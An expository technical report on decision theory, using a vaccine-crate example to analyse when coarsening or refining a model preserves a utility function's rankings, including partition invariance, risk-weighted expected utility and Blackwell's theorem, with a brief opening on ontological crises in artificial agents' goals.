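# Which distinctions an objective needs, and when they survive a change of abstraction

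## Objectives, models and levels of description

Decision theory is the study of how to rank options. In its standard form, a person assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and compares options by the average number each leads to. This requires a description, or model, of the ways the world could turn out, and any model includes some differences between situations and leaves out others. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that work in abstract decision theory offers no guidance on how to specify the set of possibilities and treats the choice of set as entirely subjective.

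That gap matters most when the model changes but the goal doesn't, because the goal may then become undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and has only a classical model of physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.

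A goal can also become ambiguous. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Once the machine's model includes neutrons, it also includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The original goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts.

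The goal may also change subtly, so that it still assigns a number to every outcome but the wrong number to some. This is probably the worst case. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces a table in which Stuart Armstrong graded what could happen to an artificial agent's goal when the agent's model changes. Armstrong gave a low danger rating to a goal so scrambled that the agent could no longer influence it, and the maximal rating to a goal with a lot of noise added, because people would find that change hard to detect. The grades are one person's judgement, but the reasoning is sound for goals of any kind, because people notice when a goal has stopped working and can repair it.

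### A crate of vaccine

A clinic has one crate of vaccine. A simple model describes whether the crate is in the fridge or on the shelf, whether it is usable or spoiled, and whether its label is red or blue. A state is one complete way things could be at a given model's level of detail, so this model has eight states, including "in the fridge, usable, red label". Who packed the crate is not part of any state, because the model does not include that information.

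Some decision theorists use the word "state" more narrowly. In Leonard Savage's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), states are the features of the world outside the agent's control, such as rain, and outcomes are what the agent ends up with, such as a miserable wet stroll. In this report, "state" covers both.

A utility function gives each state a number. For the clinic the number is 1 if the crate is usable and 0 if it is spoiled. An option is anything that can be chosen, represented by the probabilities it gives to states. Suppose the crate is usable this evening, nobody has looked at the label, and staff can leave the crate overnight in either place:

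| State in the morning | Utility | Probability, fridge overnight | Probability, shelf overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge, usable, red | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| fridge, usable, blue | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| fridge, spoiled, red | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| fridge, spoiled, blue | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| shelf, usable, red | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| shelf, usable, blue | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| shelf, spoiled, red | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| shelf, spoiled, blue | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

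The expected utility of an option is the sum, over all states, of utility times probability. It is 0.9 for the fridge and 0.4 for the shelf, so the objective ranks the fridge higher. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant preserves this ranking. For example, with utilities of 5 for usable and 1 for spoiled, the fridge scores 4.6 and the shelf 2.6.

### Partitions and sigma-algebras

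A partition puts each state in exactly one group, called a cell. Sorting the eight states by label colour gives a partition with two cells of four. The most important partition here is the objective's partition, which puts two states in the same cell exactly when the utility function gives them the same value. For the clinic, this partition also has two cells, one containing the four usable states and the other the four spoiled ones.

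Changing a label from red to blue in any state leaves the utility the same. Location doesn't affect the utility of a finished outcome either, but it does affect what happens to the vaccine overnight. We assume that label colour has no such effect and carries no information about anything that does, so it never matters to this objective. An auditor checking labels would have a different utility function and would need to know the colour. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the same point with a cyclist on the way to meet a friend. When a tyre goes flat, the immediate goal becomes fixing it, and different aspects of the bicycle become relevant.

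The objective's partition leaves out how much better one cell is than another, and that difference can determine a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order and grouping of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks higher. This complication doesn't arise with the crate because its utility takes only two values.

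Coarsening a partition means merging some of its cells, and refining it means splitting some. If the eight states start in separate cells, ignoring the label gives a coarsening with four cells. Splitting "usable" into "usable in the fridge" and "usable on the shelf" refines the objective's partition. The abstraction map is the function that sends each detailed state to its cell in the coarser model. In many pairs of partitions, such as sorting by condition and sorting by location, neither partition refines the other.

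For a continuous quantity, such as the exact temperature of the fridge, mathematicians use a sigma-algebra in place of a partition. A sigma-algebra is a collection of sets of states, called events, that contains the empty set and is closed under complement and countable union. Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*, uses an infinite series of coin tosses to show how a sigma-algebra represents information. Someone who has seen no tosses can tell whether an event happened for only two events, the certain one and the impossible one. After one toss they can tell for four, including "the first toss was heads" and "the first toss was tails", and after two tosses they can tell for sixteen. The clinic's objective has a sigma-algebra of four events: usable, spoiled, either, and neither.

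On a finite set, partitions and sigma-algebras are equivalent. Baird (2026), in *Endogenous Measures and Refinement Dynamics on Finite σ-Algebra Systems*, observes that each sigma-algebra comes from exactly one partition, whose cells are its smallest non-empty events. On an infinite set, it is better to represent a partition by all the measurable events that knowing the cell would settle. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) advises against using the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the cells, because it can leave some of these events out. Suppose the numbers between 0 and 1 are divided into single points. Someone who knows the exact number can tell whether it is below a half, but the smallest sigma-algebra containing the points holds only countable sets and their complements, so it does not include the event "below a half".

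A function is measurable with respect to a sigma-algebra when the events in it determine the function's value. For a finite partition, this means that the function is constant on each cell. The clinic's utility is measurable with respect to usable/spoiled but not fridge/shelf, since the fridge cell contains both states with utility 1 and states with utility 0. Eight states have 4,140 partitions, and the clinic's utility is measurable with respect to the 225 that never put a usable state and a spoiled state in the same cell.

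### Four questions about what a model needs

Whether a model draws the right distinctions depends on what people want to do with it, and four uses are easy to confuse.

Evaluating an outcome is the simplest task. The objective's partition is enough for it by construction, so when the clinic wants to know in the morning how well things went, staff need to know only the crate's condition.

Choosing an action can require fewer distinctions than evaluating the objective. Suppose staff find the crate in the evening and can put it in the fridge or on the shelf. The fridge is better if the vaccine is usable and no worse if it is spoiled. Using the fridge is therefore best in all eight states, so staff can choose well without knowing which state they are in, or even the vaccine's condition, which is all the objective depends on. With a third option, such as paying for a new crate, the condition may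 matter again.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give an example in which the number of variables kept depends on what the abstraction must preserve. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.) The example is a small grid world whose four variables are two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Their method kept the colour and both coordinates to preserve the value of every action, assuming the best play afterwards. It kept the two coordinates to preserve only the best action and its value, and one to preserve only the best action.

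Predicting future states can require more distinctions than evaluating the current one. A usable crate stays usable overnight with probability 0.9 in the fridge and 0.4 on the shelf. A model that merges the two locations can hold only one probability, which can't be right for both. So the clinic needs location to forecast condition, even though location has no value of its own. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a more extreme example in a model with five states. When two of them are merged, the same action from the merged state leads with certainty to one state or with certainty to another, depending on the previous action. A bisimulation is a grouping that avoids this problem by preserving rewards and the probabilities of moving between cells under every action.

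An intervention sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation only reads its value. Suppose staff move spoiled crates to the shelf to await disposal. A crate's being on the shelf is then evidence that it is spoiled, but moving it back to the fridge won't make it usable. Records of how often location and condition go together therefore help predict a crate's condition, but mislead anyone who uses them to predict the effect of moving it. A coarse model can also leave an intervention without a clear meaning. In a model with only the two cells "usable" and "spoiled", "make the crate usable" could mean chilling this crate, which works only before it spoils, or replacing the contents. Causal abstraction, the study of how causal models at two levels of detail fit together, covers when such an instruction makes sense.

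Even the label can matter for one of these uses and not the others if we drop the earlier assumption about it. Suppose the supplier puts red labels on crates from a lorry with a faulty cooler. Colour is now evidence about condition, so anyone forecasting the state of an unopened crate should look at it. It still has no place in scoring the outcome, and painting the label blue still has no effect on the vaccine.

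### Three ways a model can change

Coarsening a model removes distinctions. When the clinic stops recording label colour, its model goes from eight states to four and the objective is unaffected. If the clinic then merges all four into "one crate in stock", that single state covers cases with utility 1 and cases with utility 0, so the utility function no longer has one value there. People usually coarsen a model to save effort. Chang and Fung (2013) give reduced computation as the main motive in *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks*, which sets out procedures for models that link uncertain variables by conditional probabilities.

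Refinement keeps every old distinction and adds some, but the old model does not contain all the numbers that the new one needs. When Chang and Fung split "vehicle" into "tank" and "truck", the two new probabilities had to add up to the old one, but Chang and Fung had to choose the ratio between them, which they set at one to four. Utilities raise the same difficulty. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013), a person planning a party splits "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle", and then has to judge afresh how good an outdoor party would be in a drizzle. The clinic would face the same problem if "usable" turned out to cover both full-strength and half-strength vaccine, because someone would have to decide whether both should get a 1.

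Sometimes the fresh judgement changes the problem. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker disputing a rare orange. Each sees a choice between dividing it and fighting for it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. On reflection, they find that "divide the orange" covers several divisions. The arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind, so one of those divisions is better for both than the vague compromise they had in mind.

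Replacement changes a model without merging or splitting the old cells. In a mild case, a clinic stops recording condition and starts recording location, and anyone who still has the eight-state model can work out how the two sets of records relate. In a harder case, a chemist's model lists concentrations of molecules but has no entry for "usable", so someone has to supply the connection. In philosophy of science, a bridge law is a statement that links two theories by using terms from both. Pärnpuu argues that carrying a goal across is fairly straightforward where such a law exists, as it does between heat and the motion of molecules. When an agent learns its own model, the designer cannot write the bridge law in advance. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, concludes that such an agent's utility function has to begin as a set of specifications, to be matched later to structures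 in whatever model the agent learns.

The line between refinement and replacement is not always sharp. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) reports Karni and Vierø's distinction between refinement, which adds events over the same set of states, and expansion, which adds states. Suppose the clinic realises that someone could steal the crate, which none of its eight states covers. London and Mohseni suggest handling new actions of this sort by refining a catch-all, and the same method works for states. If the clinic's model had included a ninth state, "anything else", theft would be a refinement of it and would start with that state's utility. Without a ninth state, theft corresponds to nothing in the old model, so the old utility function has no value for it.

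## When a coarser model keeps the preference ordering

Coarsening is the easiest kind of change to analyse, because the detailed model determines every probability in the coarse one. The probability of a cell is the sum of the probabilities of its states, so a night in the fridge gives "usable" a probability of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. Utilities don't add up this way, so someone has to choose a utility for each cell, and there may be no choice that ranks the options as the original utility function does.

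### One number for each cell

Let u(s) be the utility of state s, and let v(c) be the number the coarse model assigns to cell c. An option's true score is the expected value of u, and its coarse score is the expected value of v. If every probability distribution over the states counts as an option, then some v ranks all options exactly as u does if and only if u is constant on each cell.

For one direction, suppose u is constant on each cell, and let v(c) be its value on cell c. Each option's true and coarse scores are then equal, so the rankings agree.

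For the other direction, suppose one cell c contains two states, s and t, with u(s) greater than u(t). The true ranking puts an option that leads to s for certain above one that leads to t for certain. In the coarse model, both options give probability 1 to c, so both score v(c). The coarse model therefore ties them, and no choice of v preserves the true ranking.

A partition of the crate's states keeps the whole ranking if and only if it never groups usable states with spoiled ones. There are 225 such partitions, and the coarsest is the objective's partition.

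The proof would work for any other way of scoring coarse options, because two options with the same cell probabilities are identical in the coarse model. It doesn't depend on certainty either, and would also work for two options that differ only by a probability of 0.01 moved from t to s.

A coarse model that puts s and t in the same cell, when u(s) is greater than u(t), produces reversals as well as ties. Take any two cells, a and b, with v(a) greater than v(b). One option leads to t with probability 0.99 and to a state in a with probability 0.01. Another leads to s with probability 0.99 and to a state in b with probability 0.01. The coarse model ranks the first option higher because it treats s and t as equivalent and gives a the higher value. The objective ranks the second option higher if the gap between u(s) and u(t) outweighs the difference made by the 0.01 chance. If it doesn't, replacing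 0.01 with a small enough probability produces the reversal. The coarse model can avoid such reversals only by giving every cell the same value, and then it ranks no option above another.

Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, adopts the requirement that a coarse evaluation should never place a lower scorer above a higher one. Grouping school marks into intervals meets this requirement. If 70 to 79 is "good", for example, pupils with 71 and 77 tie. But the requirement doesn't cover gambles, and grouping can reverse the ranking of a gamble and a certain outcome. If the marks are utilities and each grade is worth the midpoint of its range, then "fair" (60 to 69) is worth 64.5, "good" 74.5 and "excellent" (90 to 100) 95. A certain mark of 79 scores 74.5, while an even chance of 60 or 90 scores 79.75. The grades therefore rank the gamble higher, although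 its true average is only 75.

### Sigma-algebras and conditional expectation

When the set of states is infinite, the condition "constant on each cell" becomes "measurable". Let u be bounded, and let G be the sigma-algebra of events to which the coarse model assigns probabilities. In the coarse model, v must be measurable with respect to G. A v that ranks all options as u does exists if and only if u is also measurable with respect to G.

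If u is measurable, v can equal u. Conversely, suppose some measurable v gives the right ranking. Two utility functions that rank all probability distributions alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. So u is a positive multiple of v plus a constant, and it is measurable because v is.

It is no longer enough for the utility to be constant on each cell. In the earlier example, the numbers between 0 and 1 are divided into single points, and the sigma-algebra contains only countable sets and their complements. Suppose the utility is 1 for numbers below a half and 0 for the rest. It is constant on every cell because every cell is one point. Drawing a number uniformly from the lower half and drawing one uniformly from the upper half both give probability 0 to every countable set and probability 1 to its complement. The coarse model therefore can't distinguish the two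 draws, even though their expected utilities are 1 and 0.

Conditional expectation generalizes a cell's average utility. For an option P, the conditional expectation of u given G is the G-measurable function that has the same P-weighted average as u over every event in G. For a finite partition, its value on a cell is the sum of P(s) times u(s) over the states in the cell, divided by the cell's probability. The P-weighted average of this function over all cells equals the option's expected utility.

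Every option therefore has a v that scores it correctly. But this v depends on P, so different options may need different values for the same cell. A single v scores a set of options correctly if it is the conditional expectation under each of them. When the set includes, for every state, an option that leads to that state with certainty, v must equal u at each state, which is the measurability condition again.

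### Menus whose options share a mix

Nobody chooses from all possible probability distributions, and a coarse model can keep the preference ordering on a limited menu under weaker conditions. A cell's average utility works as its value if every option on the menu has the same mix of states within that cell. The options can differ by any amount in how probable they make each cell.

The probability an option gives a state is the probability it gives the state's cell times the state's share of that cell's probability. If these shares are the same for all options, each cell has the same average utility for every option. Multiplying each cell's probability under an option by the cell's average utility and adding the results gives the option's expected utility.

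Suppose the clinic's model records only where the crate spends the night. The utility function is not measurable with respect to location. But suppose the only options are ways of deciding where the crate goes: always the fridge, always the shelf, or wherever the person closing up puts it. Under every option, 90% of crates kept in the fridge are usable, as are 40% of those kept on the shelf. Assigning 0.9 to "fridge" and 0.4 to "shelf" therefore scores each option correctly and ranks them correctly.

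This fixed-mix condition is stricter than necessary. Equal averages are enough, so the shares of red and blue labels can vary from option to option, because colour doesn't affect utility. This weaker condition fails if a new option has a different average. For example, if someone proposes leaving the crate in a warm corridor all afternoon before refrigerating it, fewer crates in the fridge will be usable, but the location model will still value them at 0.9.

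Keeping a ranking also requires less than keeping information. Izumo calculates information loss by spreading each cell's probability evenly over its members and measuring how far the result is from the original distribution. The loss is zero only if the original was even within every cell. In Izumo's example, ten pupils take a test marked from 0 to 10. Six fail, with an average of 2.5, and four pass, with an average of 6.5. The marks are uneven within both groups, so pass/fail loses information. Yet if several classes had these same averages among their fails and passes, ranking by pass rate would still order them correctly by average mark.

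### How a fixed value reverses a ranking

Suppose the clinic is ordering a crate and must choose between two couriers. A lorry delivers 90% of the time, but only a third of the crates that arrive are usable. A cold van delivers 60% of the time, and every crate that arrives is usable. There are three states: the crate arrives usable, arrives spoiled or doesn't arrive. Their utilities are 1, 0 and 0.

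A manager simplifies the model to two outcomes, "arrived" and "did not arrive". Because 80% of past deliveries were usable, the manager values "arrived" at 0.8 and "did not arrive" at 0.

| Courier | Probability of arriving | Share of arrivals usable | Coarse score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Cold van | 0.60 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The coarse model puts the lorry first, and the clinic ends up with half as many usable crates as the van would have brought.

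With non-arrival at 0, any positive value for "arrived", not just 0.8, favours the lorry, because its chance of arriving is 0.90 and the other courier's is 0.60. Better records wouldn't correct this. If the clinic had used each courier equally often, 60% of all arrivals would have been usable, although neither courier's own rate is 60%. Setting "arrived" to 0.6 gives scores of 0.54 and 0.36, which is still the wrong order.

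Some values rank this pair correctly. If "arrived" is worth 0 and "did not arrive" is worth 1, the lorry scores 0.10 and the van 0.40. For any two options with different cell probabilities, some v will produce the desired order. But with these values of 0 and 1, a courier that never delivers anything gets a perfect score of 1, so they are useless once more options are added.

The manager's model has enough cells but groups the wrong outcomes together. Merging "arrives spoiled" with "doesn't arrive" also leaves two cells, and utility is constant within each, so that grouping keeps the whole ranking.

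### Jeffrey's formula and partition invariance

There is a well-known result that seems to contradict all this: expected utility gives the same answer on every partition. It comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory assigns a desirability to propositions. A proposition here is a set of states, and "the clinic uses the lorry" is as much a proposition as "the crate arrives". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula. Divide a proposition p into mutually exclusive ways of being true, p₁ to pₙ. Then

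Des(p) = P(p₁ | p) × Des(p₁) + … + P(pₙ | p) × Des(pₙ),

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. The desirability of a single state is its utility.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this rule partition invariant because it gives the same result for any partition. If X is an option and the cells are E₁, E₂ and so on, the desirability of X is the sum of P(Eᵢ | X) × Des(X and Eᵢ). Each Des(X and Eᵢ) is itself an average over the states in Eᵢ, weighted by their probability given X and Eᵢ. A state's total weight is therefore P(Eᵢ | X) × P(state | X and Eᵢ), which equals P(state | X) and doesn't depend on the partition.

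For the lorry, the partition by arrival gives 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.30. The partition by whether the clinic gets a usable crate gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30. Any other partition, such as one by the day's weather, would also give 0.30.

This doesn't conflict with the reversal, because the formula uses separate values for "the clinic uses the lorry and the crate arrives", which is 1/3, and "the clinic uses the van and the crate arrives", which is 1. The manager fixed one value for "arrived" in advance and used it for both. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013), which groups diseases and therapies in a detailed model of cancer treatment, avoids this mistake by assigning a utility to each pair of an action and a category. One way to set that utility is to average the detailed utilities.

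Partition invariance therefore guarantees consistency but doesn't reduce the work. Someone still has to find out that a third of the lorry's arrivals are usable, because the two-cell model doesn't contain that fact. But people can divide the work. Someone who knows the couriers can supply the value for each pair, and the clinic can do the rest with arrival rates.

"Arrived" has a desirability of its own in Jeffrey's theory, but it depends on what the person believes. The theory's Averaging axiom puts the desirability of "p or q" between those of p and q when the two can't both be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers one of two museums, and who should therefore rank "one or the other" below a sure visit to the favourite and above a sure visit to the alternative. For the crate, Averaging places the desirability of "arrived" between 0 and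 1. If the manager thinks the clinic is equally likely to use either courier, that desirability is 0.6. Once the manager is sure that the clinic will use the lorry, it falls to 1/3.

Joyce argues that any acceptable theory of choice has to be partition invariant, because people always face decisions in some simplified form. Savage's formula is sure to be right only when outcomes are detailed enough to settle everything the person cares about. Joyce's requirement seems correct for usable theories, though the defender of the next theory rejects it.

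Partition invariance does not determine which probabilities to use. If staff move spoiled crates to the shelf, then under Jeffrey's conditional probabilities a crate's location is evidence of its condition, but causal decision theorists want to count only the effect of putting it there. Joyce notes that causal decision theory, as its supporters usually formulate it, is not partition invariant. He restores the property by recalculating each cell's value using probabilities on the supposition that the person performs the act. Each theory then gives the same answer under every partition, but the two can still disagree.

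### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility (REU) for people who give extra weight to how badly things could go. If an option's possible utilities, from worst to best, are u₁ to uₙ, its REU starts with u₁, since the person is sure of getting at least that much. Each step up from one utility to the next then adds the size of the step times r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the higher utility. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, REU equals ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which shrinks every probability between 0 and 1 and so gives possible gains less weight.

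The measurability result also holds for REU, because an option's REU depends only on the probability of each utility level, and a partition with constant utility within each cell preserves those probabilities. The fixed-mix condition does not carry over, because the ranking can reverse even when each location has a fixed mix. Suppose r(p) = p² and the clinic can also use a cool box, which keeps a crate usable with probability 0.6. The REU is 0.9² = 0.81 for the fridge, 0.4² = 0.16 for the shelf and 0.6² = 0.36 for the cool box. If staff toss a coin to choose between the fridge and the shelf, the crate is usable with probability 0.65, so the true REU is 0.65² = 0.4225, which is higher than the cool box's. A location model with cell values of 0.81 and 0.16 gives the coin toss an REU of 0.16 + 0.5² × 0.65 = 0.3225, which is lower than the cool box's.

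Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give a more abstract case: a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. Its REU is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Taken alone, the two lower outcomes form an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an REU of 1/4. When they merge these two outcomes into one worth 1/4, the REU of the whole gamble falls to 4/9. Under expected utility, the merged outcome is worth 1/2 and the value of the whole gamble stays at 1.

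They go on to argue that this undermines the main reason for adopting REU, which is that it allows the common preferences in the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility can't produce both preferences, because both choices involve the same trade-off between an extra 1% chance of getting nothing and a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million. REU can produce both. For example, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sums and r(p) = p², the certain million has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.9901, while the chance of $5 million has a value of 0.02 and the chance of $1 million 0.0121.

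But "$1 million" is a coarse cell. It covers lives in which the winner falls ill or loses the money, and lives that go very well. Thoma and Weisberg replace each dollar amount with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on the original utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gamble now has a value of 0.900, higher than the 0.887 for the $1 million. The other preference is unchanged, so the Allais pattern disappears. They tried functions of the form r(p) = pˣ, with x from 1 to 10, and found none that restored it.

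A standard deviation of 0.1 does allow the pattern, for values of x from 2.05 to almost 2.9. The person would then have to think there was less than a one in a billion billion chance that misfortune could cancel out the benefit of the million. Even x = 2 is strong risk aversion. At that value, someone whose utility is proportional to money would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

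Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value in REU, and she counts this in the theory's favour because a person ought to look at final outcomes. One of her two replies about Allais is that the bell curves should be skewed. A million dollars mostly leads to a good life, with a long tail of worse ones, and the reverse holds for winning nothing. With this change, and a smaller gap between the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, she recovers the Allais pattern at what she describes as a spread of 0.17. However, that number is the curve's scale parameter. Skewing a bell curve also narrows it, so the standard deviation is about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 that she agrees is too small.

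Her better reply is that people who answer the Allais questions take them at face value, as thought experiments about prizes with no further uncertainty attached, and that REU captures how they reason about those. This protects the theory as an account of idealised choices, but it gives little help to anyone facing a real decision, where every prize has further uncertainty attached.

REU permits some merging. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* answers an objection from Rachael Briggs about a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. The three cursed states have utilities of −50, −45 and −30, and the three others have 10, 15 and 30. Buchak calls a group of states contiguous if it includes every state whose utility lies between the group's worst and best. The cursed and uncursed states each form a contiguous group, so a person can evaluate each group separately. The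 groups with and without a topping are not contiguous, because their utilities interleave.

This permission is of limited help because the probabilities of the groups have to stay fixed, as Buchak acknowledges. In Thoma and Weisberg's gamble, the two lower outcomes are contiguous, and giving the merged outcome a value of 3/8 restores the gamble's correct value of 5/9. The merged outcome's value stays at 3/8 if the top outcome improves from 2 to 10. But if the probability of the top outcome rises from a third to a half, with the other two still equally likely, the required value becomes 5/12. Options in a coarse model differ only in the probabilities of the groups, so the permission doesn't cover the comparisons the model is needed for.

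The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether it counts against the theory. It does count against using the theory to choose with a simplified model. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that when people evaluate whole courses of action over time, as many theorists think they should, REU recommends approximately what expected utility does. If so, someone who accepts REU but has only a coarse model will usually do better by calculating expected utility with that model, as Thoma and Weisberg suggest.

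### Keeping the best option, or a nearly best one

A person making a single choice only needs the model to identify the best option. Suppose the clinic replaces its van with a better one that delivers 95% of the time, and also considers a motorbike that delivers 50% of the time. Everything either vehicle delivers is usable. With "arrived" worth 0.8, the coarse scores are 0.76 for the new van, 0.72 for the lorry and 0.40 for the motorbike. The true scores are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.50. The coarse model correctly ranks the van first but wrongly ranks the lorry above the motorbike. That error matters only if the van breaks down, because the clinic would then choose the lorry.

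Bounds on the options' scores can show that a choice is safe even when the exact scores are unknown. Scoring an option with the lowest utility of any state in each cell gives a lower bound on its true score, and using the highest gives an upper bound. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* uses such bounds to check whether one action's minimum expected utility exceeds the maximum for every other action. For the original two couriers, the arrival model gives ranges of 0 to 0.9 for the lorry and 0 to 0.6 for the van, which overlap, so the test is inconclusive. If the clinic learns that all of the van's arrivals are usable and at most half of the lorry's are, the van scores 0.6 and the lorry at most 0.45. The clinic can then choose the van without knowing that the lorry's exact share is a third.

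We can also accept a limited error. Suppose each cell is valued at the midpoint between its lowest and highest utility, and let d be the largest difference in utility between two states in the same cell. Every option's coarse score is then within d/2 of its true score. The coarse model can reverse the order of two options only if their true scores are within d of each other, so choosing the option with the best coarse score loses at most d. No smaller bound is possible in general, because the model can't distinguish a cell's best state from its worst.

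Among the school grades from "fair" upwards, "excellent" has the widest range, ten marks, so choosing by midpoints loses at most ten marks. In the example of a certain 79 against an even chance of 60 or 90, it lost four. Including the lowest grade, which runs from 0 to 59, raises the limit to 59 marks. For the couriers, "arrived" contains utilities of both 0 and 1, the full range of the objective, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

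## Distinctions needed to choose well

A coarse model can score every option wrongly and still lead to the right choice if it compares the options correctly. Let U(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s. As before, U is 0.9 for refrigerating a usable crate, 0.4 for leaving it on the shelf, and 0 for either action if the crate is spoiled.

### Utilities that cancel out

Suppose a donor may already have sent the clinic a second crate of usable vaccine, which would add 1 to the clinic's utility:

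| State in the evening | Fridge | Shelf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| usable, donation coming | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| usable, no donation | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| spoiled, donation coming | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| spoiled, no donation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To predict an action's total utility, staff have to distinguish all four states. To work out how much better one action is than the other, they need only the probabilities of "usable" and "spoiled", because the donation adds the same amount to both actions. To choose, they still need no information, because the fridge is never worse than the shelf.

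Adding a constant k to every action's utility in state s adds P(s) × k to every action's expected utility, so the differences between actions stay the same. This holds only if the actions don't affect the probability of s. Suppose the first crate is usable and the donor prefers clinics with room in the fridge. The chance of a donation is 0.2 if staff put the first crate in the fridge and 0.8 if they leave it on the shelf. The fridge then scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the shelf 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so staff who ignore the donation wrongly choose the fridge.

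A partition is good enough for choosing if each cell has an action that is best in every state in the cell. If a cell has no such action, every action falls short in at least one of its states. Linglib's *Partition-Decision Adjunction*, part of a library of linguistic theory written in the proof-checking language Lean, points out that this requires less than preserving utilities, since the same action can be best in two states with different utilities.

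Unlike the objective's partition, the coarsest partition for choosing may not be unique. Suppose only action a is best in state 1, only action b is best in state 3, and both are best in state 2. State 2 can then share a cell with state 1 or state 3, and neither resulting partition is a coarsening of the other.

We can measure what a partition is worth by how much knowing the cell improves a person's choice on average. van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, applies this measure to questions, treating the possible answers as cells, and gives an example with three equally likely states:

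| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With no information, action 2 is best, with an average of 3. Suppose the person can ask whether the state is v. If it is, action 2 is still best. If it isn't, action 1 averages 2.5 and action 2 only 1, so switching gains 1.5. The state isn't v two times in three, so being able to ask raises the overall average by 1.

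Asking whether the state is u is worth 2, as much as learning the exact state. Asking whether it is w is worth nothing, because action 2 is at least tied for best after either answer. So partitions with the same number of cells can differ greatly in value.

### Blackwell's theorem

Those values depend on the utilities in the table. The statistician David Blackwell worked out which comparisons hold for every utility function. For partitions, his theorem is that when every state has a positive probability, Q is at least as useful as R for every decision if and only if Q refines R. A decision here is any set of actions with any utility function.

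For one direction, suppose Q refines R. Anyone who knows the cell of Q also knows the cell of R, so they can follow any plan based on R and may find a better one.

For the other direction, suppose Q does not refine R. Then some states s and t share a cell in Q but not in R. Let the person choose between two actions, one worth 1 in s and the other worth 1 in t, with each worth 0 in all other states. Someone who knows the cell of R can get 1 in both s and t, for an average of P(s) + P(t). Someone who knows only the cell of Q has to act the same way in s and t, so their average is at most the larger of P(s) and P(t). R is therefore better for this decision.

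Linglib's *Questions/GSVanRooyBridge.lean* has a machine-checked proof of both directions, and notes that the set of actions must be allowed to vary. With a single action, every partition is equally good. Two actions are enough, as the proof above shows. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) introduced a weaker comparison limited to problems with k decisions, but for partitions it gives the same ordering as the unrestricted comparison whenever k is at least two.

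The theorem doesn't rank most pairs of partitions, and neither the number of cells nor the amount of information determines which partition is more useful. Suppose 75% of crates are usable in the evening, and staff can either refrigerate a crate or order a replacement. Refrigerating has a utility of 0.9 if the crate is usable and 0 if it is spoiled, while a replacement has a utility of 0.7 after its cost. With no information, staff should order the replacement, because refrigerating averages only 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If they check the crate's condition, they can refrigerate usable crates and replace spoiled ones, which averages 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85.

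Suppose staff record the crate's location and label colour instead, and the four combinations are equally likely and unrelated to condition. This record contains two bits of information, as much as two coin tosses, while the condition contains only 0.81 bits. But the record doesn't help staff choose, so their average stays at 0.7. An auditor counting red labels would prefer this record to one of the crate's condition.

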